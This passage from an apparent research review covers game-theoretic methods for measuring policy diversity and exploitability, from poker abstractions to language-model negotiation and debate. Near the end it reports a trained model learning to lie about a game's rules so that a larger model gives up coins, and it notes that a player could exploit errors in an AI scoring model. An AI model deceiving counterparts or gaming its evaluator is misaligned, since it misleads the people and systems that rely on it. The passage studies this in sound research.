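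The researchers tested three versions of Qwen3-8B, a small open model: the original, one fine-tuned on a single best move per position, and one fine-tuned on all the best moves. Each version chose moves with and without written reasoning. They sampled eight moves in each of 200 positions per game. Half of the positions came from the training data, and the rest were new.

Reasoning lowered action entropy in 21 of the 24 comparisons (three versions, four games, and old or new positions). In the other three, the model nearly always chose the same move with or without reasoning. Accuracy rose substantially only in ordinary tic-tac-toe, so better play can't explain most of the lost variety. Sha and colleagues suggest that reasoning may amplify slight preferences between equally good moves, but did not test this.

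Fine-tuning on one best move per position raised accuracy but left little variety, especially with reasoning. To find out how much of this loss was unavoidable, the researchers calculated the highest entropy possible at a given accuracy. If a position has n legal moves, k of them optimal, and the player chooses an optimal one with probability p, the limit is

h₂(p) + p log₂ k + (1 − p) log₂(n − k),

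where h₂(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). With six legal moves, two of them optimal, a player who is right 80% of the time can have at most 0.72 + 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.92 bits. A perfect player can have at most 1 bit, by choosing equally between the two best moves. If only one move is optimal, a perfect player must score 0.

The fine-tuned models fell well below this limit, often early in training, before they were accurate. Part of the gap arises because plug-in estimates are biased downward, by about 0.10 bits for eight samples of an equal choice between two moves. This bias is usually larger for players whose moves are more varied, so it is unlikely to explain why reasoning scored lower.

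Training on all the best moves preserved much more variety, and with reasoning it reached similar accuracy on the training positions. Raising the temperature was less effective. Increasing it from 0.3 to 0.8 added 0.73 to the original model's entropy, but only 0.09 to that of the model fine-tuned on single moves.

A better prompt also reduced variety. The original model played 96 different games in 200 matches against a simple program. With an automatically optimized prompt, it played better but produced only 6 different games. The number of different games depends on the opponent's choices as well as the model's, so it can only be compared between players who faced the same opponents.

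### Repetition between batches

Self-play can also look varied at each step yet keep returning to the same material. In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied this in self-play where one model writes mathematics problems and another solves them. An earlier method, R-Zero, penalizes problems that share too many words with others in the same batch. The penalty fell during training, which suggested growing variety, but repetition rose by other measures.

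Li and colleagues describe two ways in which this can happen. In a local diversity illusion, the problems within each batch differ from one another but repeat problems from earlier rounds of training. In a surface diversity illusion, the wording differs but the solution method is the same. For example, one problem may ask how many chickens and rabbits have a certain number of heads and legs, and another may ask the same about cars and motorcycles and their wheels.

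The R-Diverse paper measures repetition by having GPT-4o compare each new problem with the three most similar earlier ones. The share of duplicates rose from 71% to 84% under R-Zero and fell from 59% to 53% under R-Diverse, the paper's own method. R-Diverse checks each new problem against a memory of earlier ones by comparing short programs that solve them, with names like "apples" replaced by generic variables.

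The percentages are high partly because GPT-4o had instructions to count two problems as duplicates if they used the same core technique, and to lean towards "duplicate" when in doubt. The collection of earlier problems also grew with every round, which can raise the duplicate rate even if the problem writer doesn't change. If a model chose uniformly at random from 1,000 types of problem, a new problem would match an earlier one 39% of the time after 500 problems and 63% after 1,000. The rise under R-Zero may therefore exaggerate the loss of variety. R-Diverse's duplicate rate fell even though the collection grew, which is stronger evidence that its problems became more varied.

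The solver's results also support the diagnosis. With a 4-billion-parameter model, R-Zero's average score on mathematics tests peaked at 49.1 in the third round and fell to 42.9 by the fifth, while R-Diverse reached 52.6. Removing the memory penalty and replay of old problems lowered R-Diverse's score by 3.0 points, and removing the comparison of solution methods lowered it by 2.1 points.

Both illusions could occur in a negotiation. A buyer might make only threats in one round of training, only flattery in the next, and then return to threats. Comparing messages within each round would miss this cycle. A buyer that worded the same threat in two hundred ways would create a surface illusion. However, a negotiation has no solution program to compare, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not work in areas that are hard to formalize.

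Message length can distort embedding measures too. In Tava (2026), *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, the spread of a model's messages fell by 37–39% during training, but by only about 28–32% among messages of similar length. Researchers who study debates should compare speeches of similar length, since training alone can make them much longer.

### Strategy catalogues for repeated games

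Another way to describe a policy is to match it against a list of known strategies. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) did this in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* for language models, now several generations old, that played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Their list had four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit for tat (copy the opponent's last move) and win-stay, lose-shift (repeat a move after a good result and switch after a bad one).

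A classifier was trained on simulated games whose players followed strategies such as "always defect" and "win-stay, lose-shift" but sometimes made mistakes. When the players' error rate was 5%, it identified the strategy about 94% of the time. The classifier then labeled the language models' games, and only labels with a confidence above 0.9 were kept. GPT-4o's most common label was "win-stay, lose-shift", at 34.1%, and its least common was "always defect", at 10.2%.

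The catalogue has only four strategies, so using it can never reveal a fifth. If a player's plan may depend on everything the opponent has done, ten rounds allow 2^1,023 plans that can lead to different play, or about 10^308. Most are of no interest, but the catalogue omits some simple ones, such as cooperating until the last round and then defecting. The classifier could label that plan as "always cooperate" with one error. Huynh and colleagues acknowledge that their filtering excludes hybrid strategies.

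Ten rounds of play may also fit several labels equally well. In the next table, C means cooperate and D means defect. The last strategy, which isn't in the catalogue, cooperates until the opponent defects and then defects forever.

| Strategy | If the opponent always cooperates | If the opponent defects in rounds 2 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | C C C C C | C C C C C |
| Tit for tat | C C C C C | C C D C D |
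| Win-stay, lose-shift | C C C C C | C C D D C |
| Never forgive | C C C C C | C C D D D |

No classifier could tell these four policies apart by their play against a friendly opponent. A scripted opponent that defects twice separates them within five rounds, as long as the player makes no mistakes. Two copies of a cooperative model may never defect against each other, so their games may not show differences in policy.

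When a game was ambiguous, Huynh and colleagues added every label that fit the moves. Under this rule, models defected most when playing in Arabic, followed by Vietnamese. When an appendix used the classifier's labels alone, English had the most unconditional defection and Vietnamese the most unconditional cooperation. The conclusion about Vietnamese reverses with the labelling rule, so neither version is good evidence about how language affects strategy.

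### When low diversity is a fault

A policy may have little variety because training found the best move or because training stopped exploring before finding it. In a purely transitive game, each strategy has a strength and the stronger one always wins, so a player needs only the strongest. But an opponent in a purely cyclic game, such as rock-paper-scissors, can beat a player who always makes the same move once they notice the pattern.

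Most games have both elements, and cycles don't always make variety necessary. Perez Nieves and colleagues discuss RPS-X, which adds a fourth move, X, to rock-paper-scissors. X earns 0.4 against each of the other moves, while a win among those three still earns 1. Most of the variation in payoffs comes from the cycle, yet the only equilibrium is to play X every time. Any other move loses 0.4 against X, so an opponent can't exploit a player who always chooses it.

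A varied population can still be useful in training for RPS-X, even if the final policy should always make the same move. If each version of a player trains only to beat the previous one, the versions cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back, because beating the latest version earns 1 and playing X earns only 0.4. Against an even mix of those three versions, X is the best reply, because it still earns 0.4 while each of the other moves averages 0.

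If the payoff table is known, researchers can solve it to find how much variety a safe player needs. If only the best moves are known, as in tic-tac-toe, they can compare the player's entropy with the entropy limit. A player below the limit has lost more variety than its accuracy required, but that isn't necessarily harmful. For example, a perfect tic-tac-toe player can always choose the same one of two equally good moves and still never lose.

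Researchers usually don't know the full payoff table or the best moves in a conversation, but they can test the moves that a model has stopped using. Suppose a trained buyer always opens by offering 70 for the bicycle. A researcher can replay saved negotiations with a different opening, such as a question about the bicycle's condition, and play each one to the end against a range of sellers. If the buyer earns less with every seller by asking the question, there is no sign that it lost anything by dropping it. If the buyer earns more with some sellers, it has lost a useful response. If the payoffs are equal, dropping the question was unnecessary but harmless against those sellers.

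Another test is to train a new seller against the unchanged buyer. If the seller learns to hold out for 90 because the buyer always gives in after the first refusal, the buyer is losing money by being predictable. If the new seller gains nothing, the buyer may be hard to exploit, or training may have failed to find a message that would have worked.

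## How grouping moves distorts estimates of exploitability

A test that trains a new seller against a fixed buyer can find only weaknesses that the seller's own moves expose. If the researcher first groups messages and lets the seller choose among the groups, the test covers even less and usually makes the buyer look safer than it is.

### Why a restricted search gives a lower bound

Let u(σ, π) be the average payoff of an opponent who uses policy σ against a fixed policy π, and let v be the value of the game to that opponent. In a two-player zero-sum game, the exploitability of π is

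e(π) = max over all σ of u(σ, π) − v.

A tester who searches only a limited set S of policies gets

e_S(π) = max over σ in S of u(σ, π) − v.

An unrestricted opponent could also use any policy in S, so e_S(π) can't be higher than e(π). Adding policies to S can raise e_S(π) but can't lower it.

Suppose the tester forgets to include paper when measuring the earlier player, who chooses rock 60% of the time and paper and scissors 20% each. Against this player, rock wins and loses equally often, and scissors loses an average of 0.4 per round, so the measured exploitability is 0. The true exploitability is 0.4, the average payoff from playing paper. Adding "paper" to the tester's moves would correct the measurement, but adding more wordings of rock wouldn't change it because they all have the same payoff.

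The tester must subtract the value of the full game, not that of the restricted one. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent limited to rock and scissors loses an average of 1/3 per round when both sides play optimally. If the tester subtracted −1/3 instead of 0, a player who chose all three gestures equally often would seem to have an exploitability of 1/3, although nobody can exploit that player. In a debate where the players swap sides, the value is a win rate of 50%, but in many other language games nobody knows the value.

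The policy under test must also stay the same. If the tester simplifies the player's replies as well as the opponent's, the tester is measuring a different policy, and the result could be too high or too low. The argument also assumes exact payoffs, but estimates from a sample of games can be too high.

### Missing classes and better wordings

A restricted search can miss a whole class of moves, or it can include the right class but not its best wording. To separate the two, suppose the opponent sends one message, and let g(m) be the average payoff of message m against the fixed policy. The tester has a list of move classes and asks a language model to write messages for each. The score of a class C is the average payoff of those messages, ḡ(C). The shortfall is the sum of two parts, neither of which can be negative:

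- missing classes: max g(m) over all messages − max g(m) over messages in listed classes
- wording: max g(m) over messages in listed classes − max ḡ(C) over listed classes

The next table gives invented win rates for three kinds of speech against a fixed debater.

| Class | Average wording | Best wording |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 56% | 58% |
| Attack on sources | 53% | 64% |
| Personal story | 51% | 54% |

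The debater's true exploitability is 64 − 50 = 14 points. A tester who lists all three classes measures 56 − 50 = 6 points, and the 8-point shortfall comes entirely from wording. A tester who leaves out attacks on sources also measures 6 points, but 6 points of the shortfall come from the missing class and 2 from wording. Because the measurement is the same in both cases, a tester can't use it to determine whether the list was complete.

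If the list covers every class, we can bound the shortfall. Let C* be the class that contains the best message. The tester's best score is at least the class average, ḡ(C*), so the shortfall is at most the gap between that average and the best message's score. It therefore can't exceed the largest such gap in any class, which here is 11 points, for attacks on sources. The actual shortfall is 8 points.

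The gaps can add up over a longer conversation. Suppose the opponent sends n messages, and at every point the best wording in a class beats the average by at most δ, assuming perfect play afterwards. If the tester can read the exact words of the conversation when choosing the next class, the estimate of exploitability is too low by at most nδ. A gap of 5 points per message could therefore make the estimate 20 points too low over four messages.

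This limit is hard to use because it depends on the best wording, which may be too rare to appear in a sample.

### Grouping in training and grouping in testing

Researchers use groupings to limit the policy they are training or the opponent that trains or tests it. Limiting the policy, for example to ten debating tactics, gives it less to learn. This can make the policy weaker, but a test against an unrestricted opponent would reveal the weakness. Limiting the opponent can hide the policy's weaknesses, and during training it can also create them.

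*Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* (Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues, 2009) separated these effects in Leduc hold'em, a poker game small enough to solve exactly. The deck has two jacks, two queens and two kings. Each player gets one private card, and a shared card appears after the first of two betting rounds. A player whose card matches the shared card wins, and otherwise the higher card wins.

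The researchers merged some of the private cards so that, for example, a player had to treat a jack and a queen alike. In every grouping, the player could tell only whether the shared card matched their own. The researchers solved each smaller game, then measured the first player's exploitability in the full game, in thousandths of a small bet per hand.

| First player's view of the private card | Trained against an unrestricted opponent | Trained against an opponent with the same grouping |
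|---|---|---|
| All three cards merged | 219.3 | 755.8 |
| Jack and queen merged | 69.0 | 272.2 |
| All three cards separate | 55.2 | 359.9 |

Finer groupings always helped against an unrestricted opponent. Waugh and colleagues proved this for any two-player zero-sum game. It holds because solving the game against such an opponent finds the player's safest available policy against every possible opponent, and a finer grouping only adds policies to choose from.

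When both players used the grouping, separating the jack from the queen made the first player more exploitable. Even the safest equilibrium with all three cards separate had an exploitability of 357.7, far above 272.2, so the increase did not depend on which equilibrium the program picked.

Limiting the opponent could do more harm than limiting the player. An unrestricted first player had an exploitability of 491.0 after training against an opponent who could tell the three cards apart but noticed only whether the shared card matched its own. Exploitability was less than half that, 219.3, for a first player who trained against an unrestricted opponent but couldn't tell a jack from a king before the shared card appeared.

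Adding moves can raise exploitability, as separating cards can. In a version of Leduc with free bet sizes, exploitability was 238.0 when both players could bet only all their chips. It rose to 373.3 when both could also bet the size of the pot.

Waugh and colleagues use a smaller game to explain the problem. One player picks a row, the other picks a column, and the table gives the row player's payoff.

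| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

In the full game, the row player's safest policy is to play B eight times in nine, which guarantees an average of 5.33. Suppose a researcher first allows only row B and column c. The row player has to play B, which earns at least 5 against any column, so this policy's exploitability in the full game is 0.33. If the researcher then adds row A, the row player switches to it, because A earns 8 against c. But A earns nothing against d, so exploitability rises to 5.33. A negotiator trained with a partner who can't walk away might learn to make outrageous demands for the same reason.

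Giving the opponent more moves can also make the row player's equilibrium policy more exploitable in the full game. If the column player has only a and b, any policy that plays B at least five eighths of the time is an equilibrium policy, and its exploitability in the full game is at most 1.58. Adding c leaves a single equilibrium policy, which plays B six elevenths of the time and has an exploitability of 2.06. The row player now plays A more often to do well against c, but the column player still lacks d, the move that makes A dangerous.

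### Exact tests in limit hold'em

To find out whether these problems occur only in tiny games, Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, computed exact best responses to programs that play two-player limit Texas hold'em. Visiting every game state would have taken about ten years at three billion states per second. Their method avoided repeated work and took 76 days of processor time per program, or just over a day on 72 processors.

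Seven programs from the 2010 computer poker competition had exploitabilities between 135 and 422 thousandths of a big blind per game. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand, and a player who always folds loses 750 thousandths per game. The least exploitable program lost by about 3 thousandths per game to the top-ranked program, whose exploitability was 300. Results between programs were therefore a poor guide to how much a worst-case opponent could win.

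Finer groupings of cards consistently lowered exploitability in these experiments, so the reversals in Leduc may be uncommon in larger poker games. But with longer training on the same grouping, exploitability in the grouped game kept falling, while exploitability in the full game fell quickly and then slowly rose. Someone who measured exploitability only in the grouped game would have missed this rise. The researchers compare the pattern to overfitting, in which a program keeps improving on its training data while getting worse on new data.

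Two years later, *Evaluating State-Space Abstractions in Extensive-Form Games* (Johanson, Burch and colleagues, 2013) tested CFR-BR, an algorithm that trains a player who uses a grouping of cards against an opponent who doesn't. The paper compared twelve groupings, each of which reduced the game from 3.2 × 10^14 information sets to about 57 million. Exploitability ranged from 282 to 358 when both players used the grouping in training, and from 65 to 106 when the opponent was unrestricted. Most of the exploitability therefore came from restricting the opponent in training, not from the player's own coarse view of the cards.

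The unrestricted opponent also made it easier to compare groupings. Ordinary training gave two of them almost identical exploitabilities, 282.9 and 282.4, although the second grouping's policy beat the first's by about 25 thousandths per game. With CFR-BR, their exploitabilities were 84.0 and 64.8. However, the less exploitable policies tended to lose slightly in direct matches against the more exploitable ones.

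A researcher could copy this design in a language game by limiting a debater to a few tactics and letting its training opponent write anything. But CFR-BR finds the opponent's best play by repeatedly going through the full game, which nobody can do with free text.

### Local Best Response

No-limit hold'em has the same difficulty, with more than 10^160 decision points in the competition version. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced Local Best Response, a test that requires less computation. It needs access to the tested program's strategy, which it uses to update the probability of each of the 1,326 hands the program might hold. It then compares a few possible moves, assuming that the program may fold immediately but that otherwise nobody bets again.

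Let P be the pot, c the cost of calling, w the chance of winning, f the chance that the program folds to a bet, and w′ the chance of winning if it doesn't fold. Compared with folding, calling is worth

wP − (1 − w)c,

and raising by a is worth

fP + (1 − f)[w′(P + a) − (1 − w′)(c + a)].

For example, suppose the pot is 10, calling costs nothing and the tester would win 40% of the time, so calling is worth 4. If a bet of 10 makes the program fold 60% of the time, and the tester wins 20% of the remaining hands, betting is worth 6 + 0.4 × (4 − 8) = 4.4. The tester therefore bets, despite probably having the worse hand.

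The tester follows the rules of poker, so on average it can't win more than a true best response would. Lisý and Bowling ran it against four competition programs, allowing it different sets of moves. The table gives its winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

| Tester's moves | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold and call only | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 |
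| Also pot-sized and all-in bets, in the last two rounds | 4,040 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 |
| 56 bet sizes, in all rounds | 619 | 574 | 763 | 2,429 |
| 56 bet sizes, in the last two rounds | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 |

Allowing for sampling error, each program could lose more than 3,180 per hand, over four times the 750 it would lose by always folding. Yet the matches among the top three programs of 2016, which included Slumbot and Act1, were all decided by less than 24 per hand.

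Giving the tester more moves didn't always expose more weakness. With 56 bet sizes in every round, it won less from both Hyperborean programs than when it could only fold or call. It looks only one move ahead, so it made big bets too early instead of waiting for more cards. Only an exact search is guaranteed to do at least as well when it has more moves to choose from.

Testers can miss most of a program's exploitability if they leave out moves, as happened with a fifth program. It distinguished every hand but planned only for folding, calling, pot-sized bets and all-in bets. An exact best response limited to those moves won 90 per hand. Local Best Response with 56 bet sizes won 2,403, so the restricted test had missed at least 96% of the program's exploitability. Local Best Response still won 1,849 with just a few bet sizes that the program had not planned for. It lost 536 when limited to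 the program's own bet sizes, but that loss is not evidence that the program was safe.

Lisý and Bowling blame most of the programs' losses on the grouping of cards, because the Hyperborean programs lost more than 4,700 even when the tester used only bets from their own plans. Those bets need no translation, the step in which a program treats an unfamiliar bet as a similar one it knows. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) attributes the losses to translation, but that explanation fits the fifth program better than the other four. A language player could likewise have one weakness in familiar conversations and another that only strange messages expose.

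### Error bounds for groupings

A researcher might try to prove beforehand that a grouping does little harm, instead of testing a policy afterwards. *Discretization of Continuous Action Spaces in Extensive-Form Games* (Kroer and Sandholm, 2015) does this for moves such as prices, which can take any value in a range. The researcher picks a few representative prices, solves the smaller game that allows only those, and uses the solution in the full game by treating each price as the one that represents it.

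The proof requires the same possible continuations after every price that shares a representative, so that each way the game could end after one price has a matching ending after the other. Let ε_R be the largest difference in any player's payoff between matching endings, after averaging over chance events. If the choice of price doesn't affect the probabilities of those events, an equilibrium of the smaller game is an ε-equilibrium of the full game, with

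ε = 2ε_R.

If the probabilities do change, the bound has further terms for those changes, multiplied by the largest payoff in the game.

For example, suppose a buyer whose limit is public makes one offer between 0 and 100, and the seller accepts or refuses. With ten representative prices (5, 15, ..., 95), every offer is within 5 of its representative, so the payoffs of matching endings differ by at most 5, and ε is at most 10. With a hundred evenly spaced prices, ε is at most 1.

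Even poker doesn't quite meet the condition, because the size of a bet affects which continuations are possible. A player who bets 1 from a stack of 2.5 can still call a raise of 1. After a bet of 2, the same raise would exceed the player's remaining chips. A long message can have a similar effect in a conversation with a total word limit, because it leaves less room for later arguments.

Other bounds cover groupings that merge situations instead of moves. In *A Unified Framework for Extensive-Form Game Abstraction with Bounds* (2018), Kroer and Sandholm show why these bounds require more than similar payoffs. We can read one of their counterexamples as a negotiation. A seller meets one of two buyers with equal probability and makes a blunt or friendly offer, which the buyer accepts or refuses. A deal is worth 10 to the seller. The first buyer very slightly prefers to accept blunt offers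 and refuse friendly ones, and the second prefers the reverse.

A seller who treats the buyers alike makes a deal half the time and earns an average of 5, while one who distinguishes them always makes a deal and earns 10. Every ending, such as "blunt offer, accepted", has almost the same payoff with either buyer, so the grouping fails because the buyers react differently.

The same paper gives an exact formula for the error that a grouping causes, even when the researcher has solved the smaller game only approximately. However, the formula includes each player's best response in the full game, which a tester of a language game can't compute.

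Bounds that don't need the best response can be loose. In *Imperfect-Recall Abstractions with Bounds in Games* (2018), Kroer and Sandholm bound the error from merging situations if, among other conditions, the other players make the same moves on the way to matching endings. In their experiments on a small poker game with dice, the bound was up to about a hundred times the measured error. They also proved that deciding whether a grouping of a given size can meet a given bound is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for all large games.

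### What a language game can satisfy

Some negotiations can meet the payoff requirement exactly. In the haggling game of Bergemann and colleagues, players submit offers through a separate command, so changing a chat message's wording, or even its whole meaning, doesn't change the payoff from any later sequence of offers and acceptances. A researcher could therefore put all chat in one class and get an equilibrium in which everyone ignores it, like the one in which the client ignores the builder's report. The bound would be correct, but the solution would leave out everything players might achieve by talking.

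The bounds also assume that a player responds the same way to every message in a class. A language model that gives in to "final offer" but not to "80 is my limit" violates this assumption, so a bound for the smaller game wouldn't apply to it. A researcher could enforce the assumption by replacing each incoming message with a standard sentence for its class before the model reads it. The opponent might then look for messages that the classifier misclassifies, and the bound doesn't cover those errors either.

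A judged debate is harder to handle, because the wording can affect the verdict directly. Suppose no choice of wording within a class changes the chance of winning by more than 3 percentage points, whatever the debaters say afterwards. If the other conditions hold, ε is at most 6 points. In a zero-sum game, that limits each player's exploitability to 12 points, since the player's own policy and the opponent's may each be off by up to ε.

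The 3-point limit would have to hold for every wording and every continuation, but a paraphrase test covers only a few wordings, usually in a few conversations, and reports an average effect. It can show that a 3-point difference exists, but it can't rule out a larger one elsewhere. If a single sentence in the class raised the chance of winning by 50 points in one rare exchange, ε_R could be as high as 0.5, and the bound on ε would be 1, the whole range of payoffs.

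The researcher could remove the differences between wordings by having the judge read only a standard summary of each argument. All wordings with the same summary would then be equivalent, but the bound would apply only to a debate under the new rules. A debater could still win the original debate by wording the same argument better.

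## Searching for best responses in open-ended language

A tester cannot compare 10^94 messages but can search for one that does well against a fixed policy. The result is called an approximate best response, and its true gain is a lower bound on the policy's exploitability. How close the bound is to the actual exploitability depends on the search method. A gain measured over too few games can overestimate the true gain.

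### Choosing among instructions

The simplest search compares a few instructions, such as "use a calm tone", and has a language model write the messages. Gemp and colleagues did this in 2024 with PaLM 2, a model now several generations old. The instructions varied the day of the week when scheduling a meeting, the tone when trading fruit, and the style of argument (logos, ethos or pathos) in debate. A language model scored the finished conversations, and a solver computed an equilibrium over the instructions. The table gives averages over 200 generated games.

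| Game | NashConv at the solver's equilibrium | Gain from following the solver when both players start without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 0.024 | 0.106 |
| Scheduling | 0.010 | 0.037 |
| Fruit trading | 0.009 | 0.038 |

The solver's plan clearly did better than using no instructions, and switching from it to another listed instruction would have gained very little, so NashConv was small. But NashConv would also be small if the instructions hardly changed the messages. Gemp and colleagues tested this by asking the model which instruction lay behind a message. It was right 47% of the time in debate and 43% for tones, compared with 33% for guessing, and 26% for days, compared with 14%. Either the messages often didn't follow the instructions or the model was bad at recognizing them. In one example, the model was told to propose Wednesday but wrote that it was open to meeting on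 Sunday.

The payoffs were also only estimates from the scoring model. On test conversations with known payoffs, its average error was 7% of the payoff range in scheduling and 6% in fruit trading. It once awarded points for a trade that neither player had accepted. A player who learned to trigger such errors could gain far more than 0.01, but none of the listed tones was meant to trigger them.

### Sampling for a rare reply

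Best-of-N sampling drops the list. The tester has a model write N replies to the same conversation, plays each one out against the fixed policy, and keeps the one that earns most. If the model writes a winning reply with probability p, the chance that N independent draws include it is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

To have a 95% chance of drawing a reply with probability p at least once, the number of draws N must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), or about 3/p for small p. A reply with a probability of 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 draws. A trick that needs two unusual messages in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 100, is just as hard to find unless the first message improves the results on its own.

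A good instruction can greatly shorten the search. If the same reply has a probability of 1 in 50 when the model is told to attack the opponent's sources, 149 draws are enough. The tester must find the right instruction, but there are far fewer plausible instructions than messages. Gemp and colleagues also describe showing the model earlier instructions ranked by score and asking it for better ones, so the search can build on partial successes.

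After drawing a good reply, the tester must still recognize it. Suppose 29,999 of the 30,000 replies win 50% of debates and one wins 64%. If the tester plays each reply in 100 debates, the highest score among the 29,999 will be about 70 wins, so the good reply will usually not come first. Testing in stages helps. About 850 of the 29,999 will win at least 60 debates, and the good reply will do so 83% of the time. Playing every reply that reaches 60 wins in another 1,000 debates would almost certainly identify the good one if it is still among them. The search takes nearly four million debates to find one message for one point in the conversation.

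### Why the winner needs a fresh test

Picking the best response and estimating its gain from the same games tends to overstate the gain. Suppose a tester tries 20 replies in 100 debates each, and every reply has a true win rate of 50%. The highest observed win rate will average about 59%, so the tester would report an exploitability of about 9 points even though none of these replies exploits the debater. The gain should be estimated from new debates, where the chosen reply would win 50% on average.

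A search can therefore underestimate the value of the best response by missing better responses, or overestimate it by selecting a response that scored well by luck. Scoring the selected response on fresh games removes the second error. The average score in those games is an unbiased estimate of that response's expected score and so, on average, a lower bound on the value of the best response.

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play*, used a robustness test without this safeguard. They had language models write plain-text strategies for 13 games, including several negotiations, and another model play the games using them. To test a strategy, they froze it while an attacking model read the results and rewrote its own strategy over ten rounds of four matches each. The frozen strategy's robustness is its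 lowest average payoff in any round. Their method, which repeatedly responds to a summary of the opponents' past strategies, scored 0.421, and the eight alternatives scored between 0.309 and 0.374.

If every match were a coin toss, the lowest of ten four-match averages would be about 0.14 instead of 0.5, even if the attacker learned nothing. Results in many of these games vary less than coin tosses, so the actual bias was probably smaller. Some of the decline was real, because payoffs averaged across the games fell in the early rounds and were usually lowest in rounds two to four, whereas chance alone would make every round equally likely to be the lowest. All the methods faced the same test, so their ranking is more informative than their scores. But the test penalizes strategies with more variable results, even if they aren't easier to exploit.

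In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) avoided the bias by splitting the data. Six models played matching pennies, in which one player earns more when the two choices match and the other earns more when they differ. Each model chose between two letters rather than free-text actions. Foster also raised one of the matching player's prizes. At equilibrium, this changes only the opponent's behaviour, so the matching player should still choose each action half the time. When the prize was largest, models that reasoned before answering chose the action with that prize at least 95% of the time.

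For each prompt, Foster used half of a model's choices to select the opponent's best reply and the other half to measure that reply's payoff. The table gives the opponent's gain as a percentage of its equilibrium payoff, with and without a tool that supplied random numbers. The last column gives the range of gains with the tool when the opponent knew the model's exact probabilities.

| Model | Without the tool | With the tool | Fully informed opponent |
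|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 56.2 | 13.7 | 8.7 to 18.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.8 | −1.5 | 0 to 14.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 24.1 | 11.1 | 6.3 to 16.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 23.6 | 3.7 | 0 to 18.5 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 21.5 | 3.9 | 0 to 9.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.9 | 6.6 | 0 to 15.5 |

Haiku's −1.5 could not have occurred without the split, because in this game the best reply to a set of choices always earns at least the equilibrium payoff against those same choices. The commercial models gave ten answers per prompt. If Foster had selected and scored replies on the same ten, the opponent would have appeared to gain about 8% on average even against a matching player who tossed a fair coin, although no reply can gain anything against such a player.

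The drawback of splitting is that an opponent who sees only five choices will often pick the wrong reply. Foster therefore also gives the range for a fully informed opponent, and that range includes gains of up to 14.3% against Haiku.

The random-number tool helped only the models that used it. Haiku drew a random number in nearly every decision, while Gemma did so in only 7% of decisions with the two larger prizes. When Foster instead told the models which probabilities to use, all six came close to those probabilities with the tool, but none did so reliably without it. Following a solver's plan for a language game, such as the mix of speech classes in Latent Space Policy Optimization, also requires choosing with set probabilities. A model following such a plan may therefore be easier to exploit than the plan itself, unless something outside the model makes the random choice.

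### Training an opponent

A trained opponent can build on what worked before, whereas sampling starts over with each draw. Once one player's policy is fixed, the other faces an ordinary learning problem, because nothing in its environment adapts to it. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to exploit a fixed policy and combined it with a search through possible continuations. The search used the fixed policy's probabilities to infer that player's hidden cards.

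In two small games, Leduc hold'em and liar's dice, the trained opponents found between 86% and 99.6% of the exact NashConv. Timbers and colleagues then tested the method on a version of no-limit hold'em with four kinds of move, where they could calculate the exploitability of some very simple players. The table compares it with Local Best Response, the poker test that looks one move ahead.

| Player under test | Share found by the trained opponent | Share found by Local Best Response |
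|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 100% | 99.7% |
| Always calls | 69% | 99.1% |
| Moves at random | 98.9% | 64.6% |

Local Best Response assumes that the other player will call from then on, which is right for the player who always calls and wrong for the random one. A tester can run both methods and keep the higher result, as long as that result comes from fresh games.

Timbers and colleagues also suggest recording how much training the opponent needs. A chess player who loses only to one obscure line of play is as exploitable as one who always resigns, since a perfect opponent beats both every time. But an opponent would learn almost at once to beat the one who resigns.

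None of those games uses free text, but Trust-and-Split does. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained opponents for it in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. Two players divide ten coins in each of ten rounds. Each gets a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each player sends one message of any kind, and then both state how many coins they want. If the requests total more than ten, the players split the coins in proportion to their requests.

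Players who honestly give all the coins to whoever values them more earn an average of 50 per round. If both always ask for everything, each gets five coins and earns an average of 27.5.

The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the large one, and its advantage kept growing. It learned to misstate the rules, for example. When it held scissors against rock, it claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should get the coins, and the larger model accepted this. These results are averaged over three runs, each of which took about 56 hours on one GPU. In a single run against GPT-5 nano, exploitation began after about 150 steps.

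A tester with a list of moves such as "state your hand truthfully" and "lie about your hand" could easily have missed this trick, because the hands were already known and the lie was about the rules.

Piche and colleagues then trained players with a method called Advantage Alignment, which weights each action in training by

A¹ₜ + βγ A²ₜ Σ γ^(t−k) A¹ₖ, summed over earlier turns k < t.

A¹ₜ measures how much better the player did from turn t onwards than in other games with the same deal, and A²ₜ measures the same for the opponent. γ is below 1, so older turns get less weight, and β sets the strength of the second term. If the player has been doing well, the sum is positive and training favours actions that also help the opponent, whereas if the player has been doing badly, it favours actions that hurt the opponent. The resulting players mostly cooperate but retaliate against greed.

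Against greedy opponents, Advantage Alignment players earned 26.2 per round to the opponents' 30.0, while players trained to maximize the joint total earned 17.5 to the opponents' 50.6. The researchers also trained new opponents against the frozen Advantage Alignment players in eight runs. These opponents failed to exploit them and learned to cooperate because cooperation earned them more.

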